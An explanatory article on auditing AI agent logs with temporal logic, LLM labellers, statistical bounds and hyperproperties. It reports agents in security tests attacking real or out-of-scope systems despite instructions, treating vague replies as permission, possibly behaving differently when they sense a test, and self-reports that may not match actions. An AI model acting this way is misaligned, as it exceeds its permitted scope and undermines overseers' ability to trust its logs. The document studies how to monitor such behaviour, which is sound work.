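|---|---|
| Bob works in the records department on day 11 | true |
| Bob sent M to Alice on day 11 | true |
| Day 11 is within 30 days of the request | true |
| M contains Alice's medical record | unknown |
| A response was feasible on day 3 | unknown |
| A response was feasible on day 7 | unknown |

The program has found the request, matched it with a reply and checked the deadline, which leaves an auditor with three specific questions. The residual policy also allows another proper response by day 33, in case M turns out to be an unpaid bill. But if a response was feasible on day 3, no later message can satisfy the clause, because it requires the *earliest* feasible response.

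If the log has no entry for day 5, the auditor gets no question about whether a response was feasible that day, because the clause's variable t″ ranges only over moments in the log. The residual policy would add the question if an entry for day 5 turned up later.

A correction to the log is harder to handle. Suppose the hospital discovers that Bob had left the records department on day 10. The algorithm has already replaced the statement about Bob's department with "true", so the residual policy no longer contains it. The correctness theorem covers only logs that gain information, so the auditor would have to start again from the original policy.

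### How much of HIPAA a program can check

Garg and colleagues applied the method to all 84 HIPAA clauses about transmitting information. Of these, 81 fit the restricted form of the quantifiers. The other three have subjective restrictors, but everything under those quantifiers is also subjective, so an auditor can judge each of these formulas as a whole.

The clauses contain 881 atomic statements, of which 578 are subjective, so a program could settle only 34% of them as they stand. Garg and colleagues estimate that modest design changes, such as standard message formats, would make another 402 objective, raising the figure to 80%. The table shows how these changes would affect individual clauses.

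| Share of statements a program could settle | Clauses |
|---|---|
| all | 17 |
| at least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| 50% to 80% | 29 |
| some, but less than 50% | 8 |
| none | 6 |

These figures describe the text of the law, and nobody had yet run the algorithm on a hospital's log. The figures give every clause equal weight, whether it applies every day or once a decade.

The original algorithm searches the stored log by brute force. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) presents a version that checks the policy as events arrive and keeps running summaries wherever the formula permits. On synthetic logs, this version was up to 6.5 times as fast as a brute-force program when checking HIPAA policies, and up to 1.5 times as fast when checking a financial privacy law.

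### Rewriting a formula after each step

An agent can produce thousands of messages a day, too many for people to judge every subjective predicate. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC, a system that uses a language model as the labelling function. An ordinary program then does the temporal reasoning using *formula progression*.

Progression turns a formula about the whole trace into a formula about the rest of the trace, given the labels of the current step. The rules are:

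- A predicate becomes "true" if it is among the labels, and "false" otherwise.
- For "not", "and" and "or", one progresses the parts.
- X φ becomes φ.
- G φ becomes (φ progressed) ∧ G φ.
- F φ becomes (φ progressed) ∨ F φ.
- φ U ψ becomes (ψ progressed) ∨ ((φ progressed) ∧ φ U ψ).

One rule in their experiments is that an agent that opens a door must go through it at the next step, written G(open → X through). The table shows this formula progressed over four steps.

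| Step | Action | Labels | Remaining formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open the kitchen door | open | through ∧ G(open → X through) |
| 2 | go through it | through | G(open → X through) |
| 3 | open the hall door | open | through ∧ G(open → X through) |
| 4 | look around | none | false |

Step 1 adds an obligation to the formula: to go through the door at the next step. Step 2 fulfils it. Step 3 adds another obligation, which step 4 doesn't fulfil, so the formula becomes "false" and TRAC reports a violation. TRAC also reports the steps at which the formula changed, so a person can see how it reached the verdict.

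Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labelling function is perfect, meaning that it never assigns a wrong predicate or omits a relevant one. Under that condition, any violation or satisfaction that TRAC reports is correct however the run continues.

The converse does not hold, because TRAC sometimes leaves a formula undecided when its verdict is already certain. The formula F p ∧ G ¬p is contradictory, yet progression leaves it unchanged for as long as p is false. Such formulas are rare in practice. A more common problem with stored logs is that TRAC treats a finished episode as if it could continue. A rule that the agent must eventually pay every invoice therefore stays undecided even if the log ends with an unpaid one, unless the auditor switches to the finite-trace semantics.

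Plain TRAC stops at the first violation. A variant, TRAC with Reset, restores the original formula after each verdict and continues, so it can count how often an agent breaks a rule. Alamdari and colleagues recommend it when labels are noisy, because one wrong label then doesn't decide the verdict for the whole run. However, the variant also resets after a *satisfied* verdict, which can produce false violations. In episode E2, for example, the check at step 1 satisfies the backup rule for folder B, ¬delete(B) W check(B). The reset then discards the record of that check, so the deletion at step 2 counts as a violation. To avoid this, the labelling function should report whether the agent *has checked* B so far, not just whether it is checking B now.

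TRAC can also intervene while an agent runs. It samples possible continuations up to three steps ahead, and if a violation seems likely, it can add the remaining formula to the agent's prompt in plain English. It can instead sample several actions and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations, or let a more cautious model choose the action. In every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance.

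### Small labellers against large judges

The simpler way to audit a log is to give a language model the rules and the log and have it list the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared such judges with TRAC in three simulated environments:

- In Trucks, a logistics problem from a planning competition, the agent delivers 20 packages under 27 rules. One is that package 3 must arrive before package 2.
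- In TextWorld, a text-based game, the agent cooks a meal under four rules. For instance, it may take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps.
- In ScienceWorld, the agent measures a temperature under five rules, including the one about doors.

Every audit method received the same logs, which several language models produced. Alamdari and colleagues evaluated each method over 40 runs by its F1 score, which combines the share of its reports that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds. The reference verdicts came from TRAC itself, using perfect labels that a program extracted from the simulator.

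TRAC had the highest scores throughout. Even with a small labeller such as Qwen 2.5 7B, it matched or beat the largest models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs far more to run. Showing the judges examples of violations and compliance did not close the gap, and giving them perfect labels for every step did not reliably help, so they seem to have trouble reasoning about order and timing, not recognising events.

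The comparison somewhat favours TRAC because the reference verdicts follow the logical formulas, while the judges read the rules in English. Where the English is ambiguous, a judge could lose points for a reasonable interpretation. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge better.

The accuracy of the labels varied more between environments than between models.

| Labeller | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
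|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

In Trucks, every model got more than a fifth of the labels wrong, and a larger model didn't help. Perhaps this is because many of the predicates, such as whether an area of the truck is free, depend on earlier actions. TRAC still did better than the judges there, so many of the wrong labels presumably didn't change a verdict.

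### What makes temporal rules hard for judges

To find out where judges fail, Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial traces in which each step is a sentence about a random animal, shape, colour and number. These are trivial to recognise, and their randomness prevents a model from guessing what comes next. Half the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right half the time.

The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), meaning that A occurs at some point and B at some later point. The complex rule described a branching tree of events with 16 permitted paths, and the events on each path had to occur in order. The models had no tools.

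| What varied | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models got worse from about 10 steps and fell to near chance. Frontier models stayed accurate. | Frontier models got worse too, and smaller models fell to chance. |
| Number of rules to judge at once, from 1 to 20 | Accuracy fell, notably for smaller models. | Frontier models got worse too. |
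| Number of predicates per step | Smaller models got worse. Frontier models stayed accurate. | Frontier models got worse too. |

The result for the number of complex rules is hard to interpret because the distance between events also increased, from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five. Some of the decline may be due to distance.

For seven kinds of rule, the models received an informal sentence, a precise sentence, or the precise sentence with its LTL formula. None of the three wordings reliably improved accuracy, so ambiguous English is less likely to explain the judges' poor results in the main experiment. A judge that could write and run a short program would have an easier task. Alamdari and colleagues suggest having language models write such monitors, but have not tested it.

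### How label errors spread

Soundness requires perfect labels, and no labeller in the table provides them. Suppose a rule says that an agent must never reveal a customer's address, and the labeller wrongly reports an address at 1% of the steps that contain none. If these false alarms are independent, a compliant episode of 100 steps has at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, so an auditor would flag about 63% of such episodes. Measured by step, compliance would be 99%, one point below the true value of 100%.

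| Length of episode | Compliant episodes flagged, 1% false alarms | Compliant episodes flagged, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10% | 1% |
| 100 steps | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 steps | almost all | 63% |

To flag no more than 5% of compliant 100-step episodes, the labeller can raise at most about one false alarm per 2,000 steps. If it instead flags 63.4% of compliant episodes, its flags are nearly useless when violations are rare. For example, if 10 episodes in 1,000 contain a real violation and the labeller catches all of them, the auditor receives about 638 flagged episodes, of which 628 are false alarms.

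Missed violations accumulate much less. If an agent reveals three addresses in an episode, a labeller that overlooks one address in ten will miss all three only 0.1% of the time (again assuming independence).

For a rule that something must happen at *some* step, labelling errors can have the opposite effect, because a single false detection is enough to make a violating episode pass. Suppose the agent must tell the customer at some point that the call is being recorded. If the labeller wrongly detects this announcement at 1% of steps, then 63% of 100-step episodes without it will pass.

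A rate can also be unreliable. The one-point figure assumes that each label affects only its own step, but under a rule about the past, one label can affect many later steps. If an agent logs a customer in once and then looks up 20 orders, a labeller that misses the login causes all 20 proper lookups to be counted as violations. In the backup log, a false "check C" at the start of E2 would hide the unchecked deletion two steps later and any further deletion of C in that episode.

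The errors may not be independent, because a model that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again. In the extreme case, all the false alarms fall in the same 1% of episodes, and the auditor flags only those. If instead every episode contains exactly one false alarm, the auditor flags every episode. A 1% error rate per step is compatible with both, so measuring the error rate per episode requires people to label complete episodes.

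Having a person reread only the flagged steps takes fairly little work. In 1,000 compliant episodes of 100 steps each, they would reread about 1,000 of the 100,000 steps. If a second labeller's mistakes were independent of the first one's, it could do the rereading instead and reduce the share of episodes flagged from 63% to about 1%. But if both labellers must agree, a violation goes unnoticed whenever either one misses it.

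### Degrees of belief instead of labels

A labelling function throws away its own doubts when it has to answer yes or no. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, keep them. In their logic, a predicate has an *opinion* at each step, made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations for a predicate and s against it, the usual formulas are

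belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Eight observations for a predicate and two against it give a belief of 0.67, with disbelief and uncertainty at 0.17 each. With no observations, uncertainty is 1. These values distinguish mixed evidence from no evidence, whereas a single probability of 50% could mean either. Herd and colleagues designed the logic for robots and vehicles that must act on unreliable sensors.

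The operators F and G combine the opinions from successive steps, and the user chooses how. One method adds up the observations as independent evidence, while others average them or compute a consensus. The user also chooses the thresholds at which an opinion counts as satisfying or refuting a formula. Two auditors who agree on all the evidence could therefore reach different verdicts on the same log.

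An "always" rule may even come to mean something like "usually". Suppose an agent follows a rule at 99 steps, with eight observations for compliance each time, and clearly breaks it at the last step, with eight observations against. The totals are 792 for and 8 against, so the belief that it always complied is 0.99. The paper's explanation applies the refutation threshold to the latest opinion, but its formula for G applies it to the accumulated one. With a disbelief threshold of 0.8, the single violation refutes the rule under the explanation but has almost no effect under the formula.

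Accumulating evidence suits a lasting fact, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead, better than it suits separate events, because a proper deletion on Monday is no evidence that Tuesday's deletion was proper. The logic's only temporal operators so far are "next", F and G, so it cannot directly express the backup rule, which needs "until".

Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, discuss the same problem from the perspective of programming languages. In ordinary software, a fixed procedure determines whether a predicate holds, but if a cooking agent must not use rotten food, a fallible model may have to decide what is rotten. They argue that a formal theory of such predicates is missing, one that states which of them imply or exclude one another and when new evidence should overturn an old answer. A checker with such a theory could reject a labelling in which the same piece of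 meat is both rotten and fresh, but it would not detect that a labeller consistently calls rotten meat fresh. The paper is an essay proposing a research agenda, so there is no system to test yet. Somebody would also have to write the theory for each field.

### Whether the log is complete and true

Even a perfect labeller can use only what is in the log, so two runs with the same log must get the same verdict. Garg and colleagues illustrate the effect of a missing record with a message about a patient's medication sent to someone other than the patient's doctor. HIPAA permits this if the patient has consented. If the log is complete and contains no consent, the message broke the rule. If another office might hold a consent form, the correct verdict is "unknown", and a program that treats missing entries as false could wrongly report a violation.

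A log can also be incomplete by design. Barke and Murali describe an email agent whose log records only emails read and sent. The agent reads a message, leaks a password and sends a polite reply. It has followed the rule about replying, and the log doesn't record the leak. They suggest permitting only listed actions and treating everything else as a violation, which works if the system at least registers that another action occurred.

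The same run can even produce two logs that get opposite verdicts. Suppose no agent may acquire a resource that another still holds, and a parent agent delegates its work on a file to a sub-agent. One logging system records that the parent releases the file before the sub-agent acquires it. Another records the release only after the sub-agent has finished, so the sub-agent seems to acquire a file that the parent still holds. Barke and Murali conclude that the translation from a run to a log needs its own precise definition.

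Neither audit measured how often real logs omit or misstate events. TRAC's test logs came from simulators, where a program can read the true state at every step, and Garg and colleagues assume that someone else collects the logs. They do warn that some of their rules rely on tags that the sender attaches to a message, and that a tag may not match the message's content. If a doctor sends a medical history with the tag "address", the program will check the rule for addresses.

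Agent logs have a similar weakness when a labeller reads the agent's own messages. Tool software normally records calls and results, but the agent itself writes "I have checked the backup", so that sentence alone is not evidence of a check. For important actions, an auditor can compare the log with a record that the agent can't edit, such as the file server's list of deletions. This would reveal a deletion missing from the agent's log, unless the server also failed to record it.

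## From a count in the log to a claim about the agent

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. Their task was to solve a challenge on a simulated network. The test consisted of 122 runs across seven models, and AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions of this kind in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so the model in the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5.

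| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| all | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Of the 122 runs, 112 (92%) contain no unsanctioned action, so it is false that the agents never acted outside the test, but true that they usually stayed within it if "usually" means at least 90% of runs. Mythos 5 stayed within the test in only 34 of 43 runs (79%), so the overall figure would have been lower if AISI had run that model more often. The 19 unsanctioned actions average 0.16 per run, but their share of all actions can't be calculated without the total number of actions.

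AISI also had to decide which actions counted as "unsanctioned". According to OpenAI's account of these runs, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but did not tell them how they could use the internet. AISI labelled the actions by the boundary it had intended. A labelling function that used only the text of the prompt might have given a lower count.

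### Suite claims and deployment claims

A suite claim covers only the recorded episodes, while a deployment claim covers all the episodes the agent would produce in use. "Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs" is a suite claim and needs no statistics. AISI doesn't make the deployment claim that "Mythos 5 does this in about a fifth of its runs", and says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules.

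In Huang's definition, a deployment comprises the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment, which includes the users and the mix of tasks. Changing any of these may change the runs. Huang then defines three standards that evidence can meet, called contracts:

- An *exact* contract requires the rule to hold in every run the deployment can produce, under stated assumptions. The guard for the telecom rule about ended contracts meets this standard, but only for the agent with the guard.
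- A *suite* contract requires that, on a named set of runs, the rule applied at least k times and the agent never violated it.
- A *risk* contract requires the probability of a violation to be at most ε, with a stated confidence, for a named distribution of runs.

Seven of the twenty telecom rules meet the suite contract with k = 1. With k = 100, only five would, because the other two applied in 84 and 83 runs. None meets a risk contract, since nobody has specified which distribution of customer calls the benchmark's tasks represent.

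The choice of task distribution can reverse a result. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI compared the same two models in simulated security tests, again with the filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Both results can be right, because Astra may well behave better on ordinary coding work and worse on difficult security tasks. The claim "Astra misbehaves less often than Sol" is therefore neither true nor false unless it specifies the tasks.

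### The bound after zero violations

Suppose the distribution is settled and the agent has followed a rule in all n cases where it applied. Its true violation rate p could still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows, and it reaches 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper bound on the violation rate. If the true rate were higher, a clean record of this length would occur less than 5% of the time. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

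| Independent cases without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 114 | 2.6% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Claims about what an agent does "every time" often rest on the top rows of the table. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. These results are compatible with failure rates of up to 22% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 24% for GPT-6 Astra. An infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so the verdict for that run should be "undecided". Counting it as a failure would raise GPT-6 Astra's bound to 34%. A configuration error also gave both models more access than AISI intended, so neither bound applies to the test as designed.

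### Several runs of the same task

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. In the telecom corpus, the agent attempted each of 114 tasks four times and never broke rule 10, which allows one tool call per message. Counting each task as one case gives a bound of 2.6%. Counting all 456 runs separately lowers it to about 0.65% (Huang prints 0.66%), which Huang calls optimistic.

Suppose a task's four runs always turn out alike, because some tasks lead the agent to break the rule and others don't. The second, third and fourth runs then add no information about tasks outside the suite. Counting the tasks with at least one violation is valid however strongly a task's runs depend on each other. It bounds the probability that at least one of a new task's four runs breaks the rule, and the rate per run can't be higher than that probability.

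The smaller bound does apply to the narrower question of how often the agent would break the rule if it attempted *the same* 114 tasks again. New attempts at a fixed task are independent draws. The tasks may have different violation rates, but for a given average rate, a clean record is less likely when the rates differ than when they are equal, so the formula remains valid.

For rules that apply less often, the number of tasks matters even more. The agent read the line's record before restoring it in all 83 runs where that rule applied. With four runs per task, these come from at least 21 and at most 83 tasks, so the bound is between 3.5% and 13%.

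AISI's 122 runs depend on each other, and grouping them by task would not fix this. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, most of which came from one sustained line of activity. The nine affected runs of Mythos 5 are therefore weaker evidence about its general tendencies than nine separate decisions would be.

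### Bounding "usually" when there are violations

When the agent complied in k of n independent cases, the lower bound on its compliance rate is the value q at which the chance of k or more successes is 5%:

C(n, k) qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + … + C(n, n) qⁿ = 0.05.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. If k = n, only the last term remains, and the equation gives the bound for a clean record.

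One can test "more than half" without the equation by calculating how often an agent that complies exactly half the time would do at least this well. In the backup log, the agent checked before 8 of 10 deletions. The chance of 8 or more successes in 10 at a rate of one half is (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 5.5%. So even if the ten deletions were independent, the log would narrowly fail to establish at 95% confidence that the agent checks more than half the time. The evidence is weaker still because six of the ten deletions occurred in one episode.

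The table applies the equation to several records as if all their cases were independent.

| Record | Complied | Share | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| backup log, by deletion | 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% |
| telecom: check the network before touching the SIM card | 29 of 47 | 62% | 49% |
| telecom: enable roaming when required | 57 of 93 | 61% | 52% |
| telecom: check the bill again after a payment | 81 of 83 | 98% | 93% |
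| Mythos 5: no unsanctioned action | 34 of 43 | 79% | 66% |

The second and third rows have almost the same share, but only the third supports "usually", meaning more than half, because the rule about roaming applied about twice as often. A test suite with hundreds of runs can still provide little evidence about a rule that rarely applies, and adding runs where the rule doesn't apply won't help.

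Clustering weakens these bounds too. Survey statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With four runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2.5. The 93 runs for the roaming rule would then be equivalent to about 37 independent runs, and the lower bound would fall to about 47%. Anyone with the individual verdicts can estimate ρ, or resample whole tasks at random to see how much the share varies.

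### Combining the bounds for several rules

An operator usually wants to know how often the agent breaks *any* of its rules. Huang proves that upper bounds for different rules can be added together, as long as their chances of being wrong are added too. Seven bounds of 2.6%, each with 95% confidence, give a combined bound of about 18% with 65% confidence. This holds whether or not the violations are related, but all seven bounds must concern the same deployment. For example, the zero risk of an agent with a guard can't be added to risks measured without the guard.

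When one set of runs covers all the rules, joining the rules into one formula with "and" is much better than adding their separate bounds, which is for evidence from separate test suites. If we join the seven telecom rules with clean records, the combined formula also holds in all 456 runs, so counting by task, its violation rate is at most 2.6% with 95% confidence.

A benchmark's failure rate is no substitute for such a bound. A violation either occurs in a run that the benchmark fails or in one that it passes, so

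P(violation) ≤ P(benchmark failure) + P(violation that the benchmark passes).

The 22 forbidden restorations that the telecom benchmark passed show that the last term is the difficult one. An agent could raise its score to 100% and still restore every line whose contract has ended.

### "With probability at least 0.95, always"

So far the formula has described one trace and the probability has stayed outside. In 1994 Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published a logic, now called probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), that puts the probability into the formula. Its formulas describe a Markov chain, which consists of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to the possible next ones. The formula

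P≥0.95[G ok]

is true at a state if the runs from there on which "ok" holds at every step have a total probability of at least 0.95.

This is a different claim from "always, at 95% of steps". Suppose two agents have episodes of 100 steps each. Agent A complies at every step in 95% of its episodes and at no step in the other 5%. Agent B has a 5% chance of breaking the rule at each step, independently of the other steps.

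| Claim | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Over many episodes, 95% of all steps comply. | true | true |
| With probability at least 0.95, every step of an episode complies. | true | false, the probability is 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6% |
| In every episode, at least 95% of steps comply. | false, some episodes have none | false, 38% of episodes fall short |
| At every step, the next one complies with probability at least 0.95. | false in the bad episodes | true |

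If the operator stops each episode at its first violation, agent A loses 5 episodes in 100 and agent B loses about 99. A log summary that gives only the share of compliant steps doesn't show this difference.

Dantas and colleagues also allow PCTL formulas as safety properties of a plan. But a plan has a single trace with no branching, so P≥0.95[G ok] would mean the same there as G ok. The probabilities have to come from a model of the agent, such as a Markov chain fitted to the log. For the backup log, the states are the kinds of step, and each entry below is the share of moves out of one state that lead to a given next state.

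| From | check | checked deletion | unchecked deletion | read | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 3/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| check | 1/10 | 8/10 | 0 | 0 | 1/10 |
| checked deletion | 5/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 2/8 |
| unchecked deletion | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| read | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Let c be the probability that the agent never makes an unchecked deletion after a check, and d the same probability after a checked deletion. The table gives c = 0.1c + 0.8d + 0.1 and d = 0.625c + 0.25, so c = 0.75 and d ≈ 0.72. The probability is 1 for an episode that starts with a read, which never leads to a deletion in this chain, and 0 for one that starts with an unchecked deletion. The probability that a whole episode contains no unchecked deletion is therefore 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.65.

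In the log itself, 3 of 5 episodes (60%) satisfy the rule. The two figures differ because the chain's probabilities depend only on the current step. After each checked deletion, it gives the same one-in-eight chance of an unchecked one, whether the agent has checked once or six times. That probability also depends on a single event, the deletion of C. The calculation is exact for the chain, which is only a rough model of the agent. More states would fit the agent better but leave fewer observations for estimating each transition probability.

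Several recent systems take this approach. ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and intervenes when the estimated probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. AgentGuard builds a related model while the agent runs and updates it as events arrive. Both systems' estimates for rarely observed moves need the same caution, which matters most for the rare violations an operator cares about.

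### Statistical model checking

One can also estimate the probability in P≥0.95[G ok] without a model, using statistical model checking, which runs the agent many times and evaluates G ok on each trace. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent runs are enough to estimate any such probability to within ε, with at most a δ chance of a larger error. At 95% confidence, that means 738 runs for an estimate within 5 percentage points and 18,445 for one within 1 point.

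Deciding between two rates takes fewer runs. In the early 2000s, Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons applied a test that Abraham Wald had developed in the 1940s, which examines runs one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a violation rate of 1% is acceptable, 5% is not, and the tester tolerates a 5% chance of error in either direction. Then 72 clean runs in a row are enough to accept the agent. Each violation raises the number of clean runs needed by 39, and if the first two runs both contain violations, the test rejects the agent immediately.

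A tester who stops early needs a method designed for early stopping. Running the agent until the record looks good and then applying 1 − 0.05^(1/n) to the last n runs gives a bound that is too low. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a Bayesian method that continues testing only the items whose results are still uncertain. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten rounds, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials. AISI's open-source tool, optstop, is based on the same idea.

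For very rare violations, even these savings are too small. Rare-event estimation splits the path to a violation into stages. If one run in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and one in ten of those ends in a violation, the rate is one in a thousand, and a few hundred runs can be enough to estimate it. But the tester has to restart the agent from the intermediate stages, which Huang notes is impossible with a stored log. The estimator Huang considers also guarantees only a lower bound on the violation rate, whereas a risk contract needs an upper bound.

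### Properties that compare episodes

All the formulas so far, including those inside P≥0.95[…], describe one run at a time. The claim "The agent behaves the same whether or not it is told that it is being tested" compares runs. In 2010 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such claims *hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a set of traces, and a system has it if all its traces belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of traces, and a system has it if the set of all its traces is one of those sets.

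To see why no formula over a single trace can state the claim about testing, consider four possible traces of the same task.

| Trace | Is the agent told it is a test? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | yes | asks for permission |
| T2 | no | asks for permission |
| T3 | yes | acts without permission |
| T4 | no | acts without permission |

Suppose there were a formula φ that is true of all an agent's traces exactly when the agent behaves the same in both conditions. An agent that produces only T1 and T2 behaves the same in both, so φ must be true of T1 and T2. An agent that produces only T3 and T4 also behaves the same in both, though badly, so φ must be true of T3 and T4 as well. But an agent that produces T1 and T4 asks for permission only when it is told about the test, yet φ is true of both its traces, so no such φ exists. The argument doesn't depend on temporal logic, so it also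 applies to a human reviewer who judges each transcript separately.

HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Bernd Finkbeiner and colleagues introduced in 2014, solves this by adding quantifiers over traces. If π and π′ range over traces of the same task, the claim becomes

∀π ∀π′ (told(π) ∧ ¬told(π′) → G(act(π) = act(π′))),

where told(π) describes the first step of π, and the last part compares the two traces step by step. An auditor with a stored log can check this by pairing the episodes and evaluating the part after the quantifiers on each pair.

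For language-model agents, the formula is too strict. These agents choose their words and actions partly at random, so two runs with identical prompts often differ. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of runs whether or not it is told about the test. If we pair the runs at random, one run breaks the rule and the other doesn't in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs, even though telling the agent made no difference. It is more useful to compare two probabilities, such as the rates of violation in the two conditions. HyperPCTL, a later logic that combines Hansson and Jonsson's operator with quantifiers over a system's starting states, can express that the two are equal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, a tester needs about 430 independent runs in each condition.

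Huang lists a second comparison of this kind, in which an agent's decision should depend on whether it has permission and not on irrelevant cues. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Testers would have to repeat such runs with a clear yes and with a clear no to find out whether permission governs the decision. AISI did vary the instructions, and Astra still carried out occasional attacks after the testers had written that only the listed local systems were in scope.

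AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of these results, because Astra may have behaved differently when it noticed signs of a simulation. Comparing runs with and without the sentence "this is a test" would not remove this limitation, since the agent may recognise the simulation even when testers don't tell it. Its behaviour could then match in every pair of runs and still differ in real use.

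Anthropic describes four incidents of the opposite error, in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The logs record what the models did to real systems under that false description. They include no runs in which the models were told the truth, so they can't show whether the models would have held back if they had been.
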